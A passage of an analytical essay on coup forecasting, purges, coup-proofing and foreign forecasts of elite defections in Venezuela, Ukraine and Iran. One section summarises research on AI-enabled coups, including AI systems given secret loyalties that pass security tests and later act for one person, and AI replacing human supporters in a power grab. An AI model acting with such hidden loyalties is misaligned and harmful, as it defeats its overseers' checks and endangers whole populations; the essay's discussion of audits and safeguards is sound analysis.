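Let p₁ be the chance that a coup would succeed now and p₂ the chance that it would succeed later if the ruler left his officers alone. A purge of size c reduces the later chance to p₂ / (1 + c). The officers will put up with the purge as long as waiting is no worse for them than acting now, so the largest safe purge is

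c = p₂ / p₁ − 1

If a coup has a 20% chance of succeeding now and would have a 50% chance later, the ruler can purge officers until the later chance is also 20% without provoking a coup. If the chance is 50% at both times, any purge provokes an immediate coup, because the officers would have a worse chance if they waited. So a ruler should purge when his officers are temporarily weak.

Sudduth used news reports to record military purges under 438 leaders in 111 authoritarian countries from 1969 to 2003. Purges took place in 320 of 3,200 leader-years. Sudduth estimated each leader's yearly risk of losing power to a coup with a statistical model whose predictors were much like those forecasters use. When this risk was below their country's usual level, leaders were more likely to purge the military and more likely to purge senior officers. Leaders who had come to power in a coup faced an unusually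 low risk at first, and they purged most in their early years.

Philip Roessler, a political scientist who studies African regimes, explains the early purges differently. In Sudduth's summary, he holds that new rulers exclude rivals because the threat of a coup is high. A high published forecast could therefore set off a purge if Roessler is right, but it might persuade a ruler to wait if Sudduth is. In that second case, a forecast that is too low would be the more dangerous mistake, because it could lead the ruler to dismiss officers who are still strong enough to fight back.

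Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, seems to have made that kind of mistake in October 1999. He dismissed the army chief, Pervez Musharraf, while Musharraf was abroad and poorly placed to react. Officers loyal to Musharraf refused to obey his replacement and controlled the country within 17 hours. Similarly, Idi Amin overthrew President Obote of Uganda in 1971 after Obote tried to undermine him.

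Such cases show that a purge can provoke a coup, but not how often. In one of Sudduth's models, purges are associated with about 50% higher odds that a leader loses power to a coup, but the margin of error runs from about 20% lower odds to almost triple. Sudduth (2026) reports in *Double-Edged Swords* that a military purge in the past three years reduces the likelihood of a successful attempt to remove the leader by nearly 13%. Both findings could be true if a purge raises a leader's risk of being removed for a few weeks and then lowers it for some years.

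The second figure probably understates the risk of purging in response to an alarming forecast. If leaders mostly purge when their officers are weak, the leaders in the data who purged were already fairly safe.

There is less direct evidence on concessions. Larger military budgets are associated with fewer successful coups in both Sudduth's data and the IMF team's, which is at least consistent with the second example. But a ruler who is secure for other reasons may also find it easier to pay his soldiers.

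### Trading one danger for another

Besides carrying out a purge, a ruler can respond to a warning by creating a presidential guard or militia to balance the regular army, as many rulers do. De Bruin (2018) tested whether this works in *Preventing Coups d'état*, using data on security forces in many countries and 16 case studies. Coups against rulers with rival forces were less likely to succeed, mainly because some soldiers had a reason to resist. But these rulers did not face fewer attempts, and creating a new force raised the odds of an attempt in the following year. De Bruin told Hamilton College that the new units can cause resentment in the army, and that they make a coup attempt more likely to escalate into civil war.

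A ruler's response to a forecast can make it hard to say whether the forecast came true. In an invented example, a ruler hears that he has a 5% chance of facing a coup attempt and that half of all attempts succeed, so his chance of losing power is 2.5%. He creates a new guard, which raises the chance of an attempt to 8% but cuts the success rate to a quarter, so his chance of losing power falls to 2%. He is slightly safer, although the country is more likely to see fighting. The original forecast was too low for attempts and too high for successful coups.

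*The Enemy Within* (Roessler, 2011) found that excluding an ethnic group from power in sub-Saharan Africa reduces the risk of a coup but raises the risk of civil war. The study used data on which ethnic groups held power and which had taken part in coups and rebellions. Rulers were especially likely to exclude the allies who had helped them take power. In the first three years after a purge, those allies and their ethnic groups were sixteen times more likely to rebel than when they had been at the top of the regime.

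Some of that difference may have existed before the exclusion, because rulers presumably exclude the allies they trust least. Even so, a ruler who responds to a coup forecast by expelling a whole group could lower his risk of a coup but provoke a destructive rebellion. A coup forecaster's scores would not reflect that rebellion, since Powell and Thyne don't count rebellions as coups.

Saddam Hussein's Iraq is the best-known example of a regime that weakened its military by guarding against revolt. A senior Iraqi recalled, in an account published by the NZ Herald, that Saddam chose men for key posts because they were uneducated, untalented and no threat to him. In 2001 he gave command of the Republican Guard, his best troops, to his son Qusay, whose military experience was a short stint at the Iranian front in 1984. *New Report Provides Insights into Saddam Hussein Regime* (2006), a US Defense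 Department news story, says that he worried far more about an internal revolt than about an American invasion, and that he divided up information so strictly that nobody in the regime had a clear picture.

The US-led coalition overthrew Saddam in less than three weeks in 2003, and a RAND (2007) study examined why his forces had done so little fighting. The invaders were so much stronger that Iraq would surely have lost even without coup-proofing, so the defeat alone is weak evidence about its effects. The war with Iran allows a better comparison. Sudduth recounts that Saddam came to fear that defeat would cost him his position, so he began to promote officers on merit and let commanders communicate and train. The army's performance improved rapidly in 1987 and 1988, but Iran was also exhausted by then, so the reforms may not fully explain the improvement.

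Saddam had good reason to fear his officers, and his precautions against them worked until a foreign army removed him in 2003. A forecaster who had given Iraq a very low risk of a coup that year would therefore have scored well, even though Saddam lost power.

### Has a published forecast ever triggered a purge or a coup?

Nobody appears to have documented such a case. The closest example is a dispute in Turkey over a sentence in a report rather than a probability.

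In *Turkey's Nationalist Course*, a RAND Corporation report for the US Army, Flanagan, Larrabee and colleagues (2020) described mid-level Turkish officers as frustrated with their leaders and afraid of losing their posts in the purges that followed the failed 2016 coup. They wrote that the discontent "could even lead to another coup attempt at some point". They added that President Erdoğan appeared to take the threat seriously, Middle East Eye reported.

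The report caused an uproar. The columnist Abdülkadir Selvi wrote that people saw it as an American order to carry out a coup in 2020, according to Proto Thema. The ruling party played down the danger, and one of its officials listed four ways in which conditions differed from 2016, Duvar English reported. No coup attempt followed that year. The purges continued, but they had already been under way for more than three years, and if Erdoğan took the threat seriously before RAND published the report, he can't have learned of it from RAND.

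A private warning may have changed the course of Turkey's 2016 coup attempt, though the only evidence is rumour. MERIP's *Turkey in a Tailspin* (2016) mentions conflicting rumours about Hakan Fidan, the head of Turkish intelligence. One is that he failed badly, and another is that he helped defeat the coup by forcing the plotters to move too early. If the second is true, a warning brought the coup forward and helped it fail.

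A forecast can also serve as a pretext. Mali's junta could have cited CoupCast's estimate to support its doubtful story about a foiled coup in 2022, but there is no sign that it did.

The lack of documented cases of forecasts doing harm is mildly reassuring, but such cases would be hard to find even if they were common. Rulers seldom explain their purges honestly. Forecasts also tend to name countries whose rulers already know they are in danger, so a purge after publication might have happened anyway.

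An experiment could test whether publishing forecasts raises or lowers the risk. A forecaster with 20 high-risk countries could choose ten at random each year, publish their names and keep the other ten secret. If publication raised the risk from 5% to 15%, as in the first example, the experiment would need about 14 years to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. If publication raised the risk only to 7%, it would need more than 200 years. There is also an obvious ethical objection to publishing a list to see whether it causes coups. Small effects will therefore probably never be detected, and decisions about publication have to rest mainly on reasoning about who would read the forecast and what they could do.

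### AI and the ruler's own picture

Rulers also make their own forecasts, and AI could make these better or worse. In *Spirals of Delusion*, published in *Foreign Affairs* in 2022, Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace argued that it could easily make them worse. They point out that subordinates already hide bad news from autocrats. A system trained on what frightened people write and report will absorb the same distortions, and the ruler may trust its output more because it comes from a machine. Elections and a free press correct some of the mistakes leaders make in democracies, but autocrats have fewer such checks.

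Suppose that 20 of a ruler's 200 officials are discontented and ten of them show it. An AI system that reads their messages estimates discontent at 5%. The ruler purges the ten. This alarms the others, and 30 of the remaining 190 are now discontented, but only two are careless enough to show it. The system's estimate falls to about 1%, although actual discontent has risen from 10% to 16%. If the system is trained on its own estimates from this episode, it will learn to predict that purges reduce discontent.

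China may be heading for a version of this problem. Xi Jinping has removed five of the six generals on the Central Military Commission since 2022. The defence ministry announced in January 2026 that one of them, vice-chairman Zhang Youxia, was under investigation. Sudduth expects the remaining officers to filter what they tell Xi, since few will want to bring him bad news. An AI system that relied on their reports would be working from the same filtered information.

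However, an AI system can also track movements, payments and contacts, which are harder to fake than professed enthusiasm. Martin Beraja and colleagues found in *AI-tocracy* (2023) that Chinese local governments bought more facial-recognition technology after unrest, and that these purchases reduced later unrest. Surveillance can evidently help a regime even if it doesn't reveal what people think. But protesters have to gather in public, while two generals who already meet every week can plot without changing their routine. The argument that AI will mislead rulers therefore seems more convincing for elite loyalty than for street protest, although nobody has tested it in either case on a ruler's actual systems.

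AI might also change what a ruler has to fear. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) point out in *AI-Enabled Coups* that even dictators need soldiers who will fire and civil servants who will carry out instructions. In Madagascar, CAPSAT could bring down the president because he needed its soldiers and they changed sides. Davidson and colleagues argue that sufficiently advanced AI could replace such people with systems loyal to a single person, who would then need no human supporters to seize or keep power.

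They describe two further dangers. An AI developer could give its systems a secret loyalty, so that military robots pass every security test and later carry out a coup. Or a few people could have sole access to AI that is better than any human at planning, persuasion or hacking, and use it to gather power until they can take over.

These arguments concern systems more capable than the best human experts, and no army has yet handed its command to such systems. If one did, the historical record would become a poorer guide. Every coup used to train forecasting models depended on people deciding whether to obey. Forecasters could learn less from unpaid wages and mutinies in an army with few soldiers. A plot might need two or three people instead of dozens, which would leave fewer signs. The most likely culprit might be the ruler himself, and a ruler seizing extra powers would not count as a coup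 under Powell and Thyne's definition. A model could therefore correctly forecast that coups by officers were becoming rarer but miss the larger danger of a power grab by the ruler.

Among other safeguards, Davidson and colleagues want AI projects to audit their systems for secret loyalties, and governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. Using several suppliers resembles maintaining rival armed forces, which De Bruin studied. If the comparison holds, using several suppliers would make an AI-enabled coup more likely to fail but wouldn't necessarily discourage anyone from attempting one.

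### Publication or secrecy

Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished private predictions, which can't affect events, from public ones, which can. A coup forecast can be secret without being private in this sense. A consultant's confidential list of disloyal generals could easily cause a purge if the ruler receives it, while a public ranking that the ruler never reads would not. The effect depends on whether someone who can act on the forecast learns anything new from it. That person might be the ruler, an officer looking for signs that others expect a coup, or a foreign government.

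Cebotari and colleagues at the IMF suggest using their model to monitor fragile countries, but they do not publish results for countries with a high estimated risk and no coup, because of "understandable sensitivities around such predictions". They don't explain these sensitivities, but one plausible concern is that the IMF's opinion affects lenders and investors. If a high estimate frightened them away, growth would slow and the currency might fall, and low growth and high inflation raise the risk in the team's own model. The same estimate would have far less effect if it were published on a website run by two political scientists.

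Keeping forecasts secret prevents outsiders from checking them. It also deprives aid agencies and small states without intelligence services of a warning that larger governments can produce for themselves. The people who live in a high-risk country perhaps have the best claim to know, but they are the least likely to see a confidential estimate.

Delaying publication is a common compromise, but it conceals very little in yearly rankings, because the underlying conditions change so slowly that anyone who reads last year's list can guess most of this year's. For the same reason, a ruler would learn little from the current list, so the case for publishing country rankings, along with their past errors, is fairly strong.

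A forecast that a coup is likely next month is different, because both the ruler and his officers could learn something new from it. Delaying publication works better here, since the information goes out of date. On the day he makes the forecast, the forecaster can publish a cryptographic fingerprint of it, a short code that reveals nothing about the contents but lets anyone confirm later that he hasn't altered them. When he releases the full forecast a year later, others can score it as a forecast made in advance that the public could not have acted on. He would still have to disclose which officials saw it early, because their reactions could have changed the result.

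Forecasts about named officials are the hardest to justify publishing, even after a delay. In the example of 200 officials, more than nine in ten people on the list would be loyal. A year's delay would not protect those still in office, and each would have a new reason to wonder whether the ruler still trusted him.

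## What happens when states act on forecasts of a rival's defections?

Foreign governments also act on forecasts of disloyalty. A government that expects a rival's generals to change sides may back an uprising or invade with a smaller force than it would otherwise need. The table compares four recent cases.

| Case | Forecast | Evidence | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venezuela, April 2019 | Senior officials would desert President Maduro | Promises made in secret talks | The opposition launched an uprising | One senior official acted; Maduro stayed |
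| Ukraine, February 2022 | The government would freeze and local units would give up | Russian agents inside the state | Russia invaded | Some officials yielded, mostly in the south |
| Venezuela, January 2026 | Maduro's allies could keep order without him | CIA analysis | US forces seized Maduro, and Washington worked with his deputy | She kept power and replaced most regional commanders |
| Iran, February 2026 | Israel expected an attack to bring down the regime; US analysts did not | Israeli and US intelligence | The two countries attacked | The regime survived, with few senior defections |

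No published account documents a machine forecast of defections in any of these cases. The forecasts came from spies, exiles, secret talks and analysts' judgement, so the cases are only analogies for what might happen if governments relied on models.

### Venezuela in 2019

In early 2019 the United States recognised Juan Guaidó, the head of Venezuela's National Assembly, as interim president. Axios' *The day Maduro almost fell* (2021) describes the plan to put him in power. The head of the secret police would help the opposition leader Leopoldo López escape house arrest. The chief justice, Maikel Moreno, would declare Nicolás Maduro illegitimate, and the defence minister, Vladimir Padrino, would align the army with the court. A go-between who had sounded out Maduro's inner circle told Axios that "we never received a no from anybody".

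Guaidó and López appeared together before dawn on 30 April and called on people to protest in the streets. The secret police chief, Manuel Cristopher Figuera, had done his part, but Moreno and Padrino did nothing. Four protesters died, and the next morning Padrino appeared on television beside Maduro.

The organisers should have been worried that no official refused. Suppose that 20% of the officials they approached meant to defect, and that all of these said yes. Suppose that 80% of the others also said yes, either to protect themselves in case the plot succeeded or because they were reporting to Maduro. The chance that an official who said yes would defect is then 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8), or about 24%, only slightly higher than the 20% chance before he was asked.

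One person quoted in the Buenos Aires Times said Padrino took part in the talks while keeping Maduro and his Russian and Cuban allies informed. Another said the plotters moved on the 30th because they believed Maduro had begun to find out about the plot the day before.

That afternoon John Bolton, the US national security adviser, said publicly that Moreno, Padrino and the commander of the presidential guard had agreed that Maduro must go. Defense One's *How an Elaborate Plan to Topple Venezuela's President Went Wrong* (2019) reports that he also suggested they had been promised an amnesty and an end to US sanctions. Oxford Analytica's *Abortive Venezuela uprising weakens Maduro and Guaido* noted that nobody had produced evidence for such accounts, and judged that Bolton probably meant to divide Maduro's circle.

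If so, it didn't work. Maduro assured his military chiefs of his loyalty, and the go-between believes the army might have turned on Maduro if he had fired them. That fits Sudduth's argument that a purge is most dangerous when officers are strong enough to resist it.

### Ukraine in 2022

Russia relied much more heavily on defections in its plan to occupy Ukraine. *Preliminary Lessons from Russia's Unconventional Operations During the Russo-Ukrainian War* (Watling, Danylyuk and Reynolds, 2023), a study for the British defence institute RUSI, reconstructs the plan from captured documents and interviews with Ukrainian officials. In July 2021, the FSB, Russia's security service, apparently received orders to prepare for an occupation. It expanded its Ukraine section from about two dozen people to more than 200. That autumn, Russian agents in Ukraine took short holidays in Turkey, Cyprus and Egypt,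 where they met their handlers.

Under the plan, which didn't require Ukraine's government to surrender, agents in the middle ranks would stop answering messages, cutting off local units from Kyiv. Others would persuade commanders that resistance would only waste lives. Russian troops would then occupy the capital within 72 hours. The FSB's helpers had already rented flats near the buildings that special forces were to use. Because the planners expected little resistance, the army set out in long, poorly protected convoys without enough fuel or ammunition.

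Some Ukrainian officials did yield. When the guards at the Chornobyl nuclear plant asked the head of security what to do, he advised them to surrender, and the Russians took the plant within two hours. Watling and colleagues report similar episodes across southern Ukraine, and say that many mid-level officials who were Russian agents fell silent or left their posts. Ukrainian prosecutors accuse Oleg Kulinich, a general in the security service, of suppressing intelligence about the coming attack from Crimea.

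Elsewhere the plan failed. Most of the government kept working, and many agents froze or broke contact once Russian troops missed their first objectives. A policeman who had sold information to a colleague for extra money might be unwilling to guide tanks into his own city. Even some members of a pro-Russian street organisation publicly condemned the invasion.

The planners seem to have confused the chance that officials would co-operate if the invasion went quickly with the overall chance that they would co-operate. Suppose an official has a 70% chance of co-operating if Russian troops hold his town within three days, and a 10% chance if they don't. If the troops have a 30% chance of getting there in time, the chance that he co-operates is 0.3 × 70% + 0.7 × 10%, or 28%. A planner who assumes a quick victory will put it at 70%, and may then rely on that co-operation to win quickly.

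RUSI's *The Intellectual Failures Behind Russia's Bungled Invasion* finds that the FSB made a related error in its research when it treated Ukrainians' prewar discontent with their government as a guide to how they would behave after an attack.

Much of the evidence comes from Ukrainian agencies with an interest in how the story is told, and some of the alleged agents have been accused but not convicted. Advising outnumbered guards to surrender may also be prudence rather than betrayal.

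### Venezuela in 2026

The CIA's forecast for Venezuela concerned who could hold the elite together. Ward, Volz and Bergengruen report in *CIA Concluded Regime Loyalists Were Best Placed to Lead Venezuela After Maduro* that the agency named Vice-President Delcy Rodríguez and two other senior figures as able to keep order if Maduro lost power. It expected the opposition leaders, María Corina Machado and Edmundo González, to face resistance from the security services and drug traffickers.

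The assessment was one factor in President Trump's decision to back Rodríguez after US forces seized Maduro on 3 January. Another was the failure of 2019, which had convinced Trump that the opposition promised more than it could deliver.

An early assessment by the agency portrayed Rodríguez as a negotiator rather than an ideologue, according to The Latin Times. That is closer to a forecast about a named official than most published examples are. She soon signalled that she would work with Washington, but by then a raid had shown what could happen to her if she refused, so her co-operation is weak evidence that the profile was accurate.

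The forecast about order has held up so far, although nobody can know how Machado would have done. It was less useful for predicting which of Maduro's allies would keep their jobs. By June, Padrino and others had lost theirs, according to Semana's *Delcy Rodríguez sigue con la limpieza en Venezuela* (2026). Barraez (2026) reports in *Delcy Rodríguez reconfiguró casi todo el mando militar territorial en Venezuela* that by mid-August only one of the 29 commanders of Venezuela's regional defence zones still held the same post as before the raid.

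### Iran in 2026

On 11 February Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and the director of its foreign intelligence service, the Mossad, made the case to Trump for attacking Iran (The Irish Times, *Netanyahu persuaded, Vance raised concerns*, 2026). The Israelis expected street protests to resume with the Mossad's help, and argued that heavy bombing could then allow the opposition to overthrow the regime. They said Kurdish fighters might also invade from Iraq.

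US analysts divided the proposal into four parts and assessed them overnight. They thought the United States could kill the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and cripple Iran's ability to threaten its neighbours. They considered the other two parts, a popular uprising and a new secular government, unrealistic. The CIA's director called the plans for regime change "farcical".

Other US assessments were similar. The National Intelligence Council, which writes joint assessments for US intelligence agencies, concluded that neither a short nor a long campaign was likely to produce a new government, according to *U.S. intel assessment* (Price and Jalonick, 2026). The CIA expected hardliners from the Revolutionary Guard, the force that protects clerical rule, to replace Khamenei if he died, but it wasn't certain of any scenario, according to *Prior to Iran attacks, CIA assessed Khamenei would be replaced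 by IRCG* (Banco, 2026).

The attack on 28 February killed Khamenei, and the clerics chose his son to succeed him. The Washington Institute's *For Iranians to Rise Up, a Clear Path for Regime Defectors* counts five reported high-level defections, four of them by diplomats. Two of the five came in January, before the war. When US officials spoke of widespread defections, they appear to have meant soldiers who left their posts. According to PBS, six months into the war the Guard's acting commander had been confirmed in his job and the leadership was emphasising unity.

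The US analysts' forecast has done better than the Israeli one, but the comparison isn't entirely fair. Eyal (2026), in *Kurds, Ahmadinejad and a march on Tehran*, reports that Washington halted the central operation in the Israeli plan, and that the Mossad had told Israeli ministers to expect regime change within "one to three years". On that timetable, the forecast could still come true as late as February 2029.

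The US forecast is hard to score too, because the published accounts give no probability. Under the US intelligence agencies' standard, "unlikely" means a probability of 20–45%. On the day of the attack, traders on the prediction market Polymarket put the regime's chance of surviving the operation at 59%, according to Arab News' *How long can Iran's regime fight on?* (2026). The implied 41% chance of its fall is within the "unlikely" range, though many people would call it a serious possibility.

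It is also unclear how much the hope of an uprising mattered to the US decision. Trump said that regime change would be "their problem", and he remained interested in killing Iran's leaders and destroying its military. RUSI's *Missing Intelligence* argues that the easy capture of Maduro had raised his expectations. If so, Venezuela was a poor precedent for regime change, because the United States had left most of the regime there in place.

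### Threats, contacts and pressure to please

Russia based its plan for invading Ukraine on a forecast of defections, which makes the invasion the clearest example of how such a forecast can encourage an attack. The invasion then changed the loyalties Russia had tried to predict.

Threats can have the same effect. On the first day of the war, Trump promised immunity to members of Iran's armed forces who laid down their weapons and "certain death" to those who didn't. By the same rule as for joining a coup, an officer should defect if he puts the chance of success above k / (b + c + k), where k is what he loses by defecting if the regime survives, and b + c is how much better off he is than a loyal colleague if it falls. A threat against loyalists raises c, so it should encourage defection, but only if the officer believes that defecting will protect him. With k = 3 and b + c = 3, he needs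 to be 50% sure that the regime will fall. If b + c is only 0.5 because he expects the victors to punish him almost as harshly as those who stayed loyal, he needs to be 86% sure.

The Washington Institute argues that Iranian officials had little reason to believe the offer. Neither the United States nor Israel named a country that would take in defectors, publicly offered them money, or guaranteed that senior officials wouldn't face trial. Iraq was a discouraging example, because after the 2003 invasion the victors purged members of the ruling party and many officers joined the insurgency.

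Attempts to find defectors can also expose them. Reza Pahlavi, the exiled son of Iran's last shah, said in January that more than 100,000 people in the security forces and ministries had used a QR code to sign up as potential defectors. The Washington Institute's analyst knew of no government that had offered to vet them. Some may have been regime agents, and if the regime had obtained the list, it would have known whom to arrest. There is no sign that this happened, but Just Security reports that Iran was arresting people it accused of helping the United States or Israel.

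Even talks that lead nowhere can make an official look disloyal. Reuters' *Before Maduro's capture in Venezuela, US spoke with minister* reports that US officials had been talking to the interior minister, Diosdado Cabello, for months before the raid. A suspicious colleague could easily take those contacts as evidence that Cabello betrayed Maduro, though they don't show that he did.

Forecasters may also tell a leader what he wants to hear. According to Watling and colleagues, senior Russian intelligence officials recommended postponing the invasion until the summer of 2022 because the unrest the plan required hadn't happened. Moscow went ahead anyway. Watling and colleagues conclude that the services had orders to make an occupation possible by a set date, not to judge whether it would work. Agents had exaggerated their influence, and former Ukrainian officials living in Moscow had a motive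 to encourage an invasion that might return them to power.

US analysts gave unwelcome advice on Iran even though they had reason to worry about losing their jobs. In 2025 the director of national intelligence fired the National Intelligence Council's acting head after the release of a memo that contradicted the administration's claims about Venezuela.

### Planted evidence and the Tukhachevsky affair

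A state can also fake signs of disloyalty to get a rival to punish loyal people. The most famous example is probably misleading.

In June 1937 a secret Soviet court convicted Marshal Mikhail Tukhachevsky and seven other senior commanders of conspiring with Germany, and executioners shot them within hours. In the popular version of events, the Nazi security service forged letters between Tukhachevsky and German generals and passed them to Stalin through President Beneš of Czechoslovakia. Walter Schellenberg, a senior officer in that service, gave this account in his memoirs.

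Historians have good reasons to doubt that the forgery caused the purge. The prosecution relied on confessions obtained by torture, not on German letters, and no forged file has turned up in the case records. Schellenberg also had a motive to exaggerate his service's success. In *The Red Army and the Great Terror* (2015), Peter Whitewood argues that Stalin had come to believe foreign agents had infiltrated the army. If the Germans did send forged letters, the letters probably only reinforced a suspicion Stalin already held.

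Either way, more than 30,000 Soviet officers lost their posts in 1937 and 1938, though many later returned. The authorities cleared Tukhachevsky in 1957.

Planted evidence is dangerous even if the ruler weighs it carefully. Suppose that one of 100 generals is disloyal, and that incriminating letters name about half of all disloyal generals and, through malice or error, about 1% of loyal ones. A general named in such a letter then has a 34% chance of being disloyal (0.5 / 1.49). If a rival forges letters naming five more loyal generals, the chance falls to about 8% (0.5 / 6.49).

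A ruler who doesn't know about the forgeries will still take each letter to mean a 34% chance of defection. The rival will also choose carefully whom to frame, so the purge is likely to remove the ablest commanders.

Forged documents could also mislead language-model forecasters, which rely on the documents they find. If 20 websites repeat one forged letter, a system that counts them as separate sources will be far too confident. Nobody appears to have documented a state deceiving another's forecasting system in this way. The long-standing defence is to ask where each report came from and who would benefit if people believed it.

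### AI in intelligence and military planning

Governments now use language models in intelligence and military work. In July 2025 the US Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The public record contains very little about forecasting with language models, and the closest documented example is the CIA's simulations of foreign leaders.

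The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2026 that the US military had used Anthropic's model, Claude, in the operation to capture Maduro. It also reported that the command responsible for the Middle East used Claude for intelligence assessments, identifying targets and simulating battles, including during the attack on Iran. Neither report describes an estimate of whether Venezuelan or Iranian officials would defect. The intelligence assessments could have included such estimates or been summaries of intercepted messages.

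In the study by Li and colleagues, the models first predicted that the conflict would be contained quickly, then moved towards predicting a long war of attrition as more news arrived. An adviser who consulted a public model on the first day of the war could have found support for expecting a short one.

States that use similar models might also make the same mistakes. Suppose two allies each use a system with a 20% chance of wrongly predicting that a rival's elite will split. If the errors are independent, both systems will be wrong only 4% of the time, so agreement between them is a good reason for more confidence. That figure could be nearly 20% if both allies use the same model and the same news, and the second forecast would then add almost no evidence to the first.

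There is some evidence that different models make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared hundreds of models and found that, on one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. But those were ordinary test questions, and nobody has shown that two governments misjudged a rival because their models shared an error. In February 2026 the human analysts of two close allies disagreed sharply about Iran, which gave Trump a warning he might not have had if both allies had relied on the same model.

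### When acting early helps

Ukraine also provides the best argument for acting on forecasts of defection. Before the invasion, Western intelligence services told Kyiv about Russia's plans to destabilise the country and about people involved in them, and made some of the plans public. In January 2022 Ukraine arrested a police colonel whom it accused of taking money to organise violent protests. Watling and colleagues consider the Western warnings an important reason why the unrest did not happen.

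The warnings didn't lead to everyone being caught, since Kulinich stayed in his post until after the invasion. But arresting a suspect on specific evidence is very different from purging everyone who fits a suspicious profile.

Other responses are useful whether or not anyone defects. A government can move embassy staff, warn its citizens, store medical supplies near a border or plan how to keep dangerous weapons secure. In late 1991, after the failed Soviet coup, the US Congress authorised up to $400 million to help secure and dismantle Soviet weapons as the country broke up. The money would have been well spent even if the Soviet Union had survived. By contrast, an invasion that relies on defections can be a disaster if they don't happen.

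The Council on Foreign Relations argues that the United States has the most influence when democracy first begins to erode, before a junta can look for other foreign partners. Once a coup has begun, the United States can help a shaky attempt succeed by declaring too early that a coup has taken place, but if it waits too long, it may appear to accept the new rulers.

### Safeguards for decision-makers

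Dividing a plan into parts, as the US analysts did with Iran, is an effective safeguard that takes little effort. "The attack will succeed" combines a claim about missiles with a claim about the loyalty of thousands of people. Separating the two shows which part rests on good evidence. Analysts should also give a probability for each course of action, because officials who are unhappy in peacetime may behave differently under bombardment.

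Ranges help only if the audience takes them in. One Israeli minister told Eyal that he and his colleagues had understood that they were going for "rapid and sweeping regime change", although the Mossad's presentation gave a range of one to three years. A set of dated probabilities, such as 5% within three months, 15% within a year and 30% within three years, would have been harder to misread. (These numbers are invented.)

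The people who would run an operation shouldn't be the only ones to forecast its results. The Mossad was the main planner and advocate of the effort to topple Iran's regime, and the FSB helped plan the occupation of Ukraine. Both agencies knew a great deal about their targets, but they also had a stake in the forecasts.

Dissent is valuable but doesn't guarantee a better decision. Vice-President JD Vance openly opposed the war with Iran, and General Dan Caine, Trump's top military adviser, warned him that the Israelis "oversell". Trump went ahead anyway, and his planning group left out the director of national intelligence and the officials who would have to deal with a disruption to oil supplies. Treverton, in *How the National Security Council typically functions*, writes that earlier administrations gave the intelligence agencies a much larger role in decisions about war.

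Recording forecasts would make it easier to learn from them. Malekafzali (2026) reports in *The Mossad Suffers a Crushing Defeat Entirely of Its Own Making* that the Mossad's new director dismissed the heads of its intelligence directorate and Iran division in August 2026. Without a record of the probabilities these officials gave, outsiders can't tell whether their forecasts were bad or ministers misunderstood sensible ones. Dismissing people for a single bad outcome could also teach their successors to make vague forecasts.

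Few countries face enough such crises to test a forecaster on regime collapse alone, but planners can score forecasts of the steps a plan depends on much sooner. They could record the chance that protests will start within two weeks, that a particular garrison will refuse orders, or that at least three ministers will have defected within a month. They could also agree in advance to stop if the early steps fail. Russia's plan had something close to such a test, because it called for mass unrest before the invasion, but the Kremlin invaded even though the unrest didn't come.
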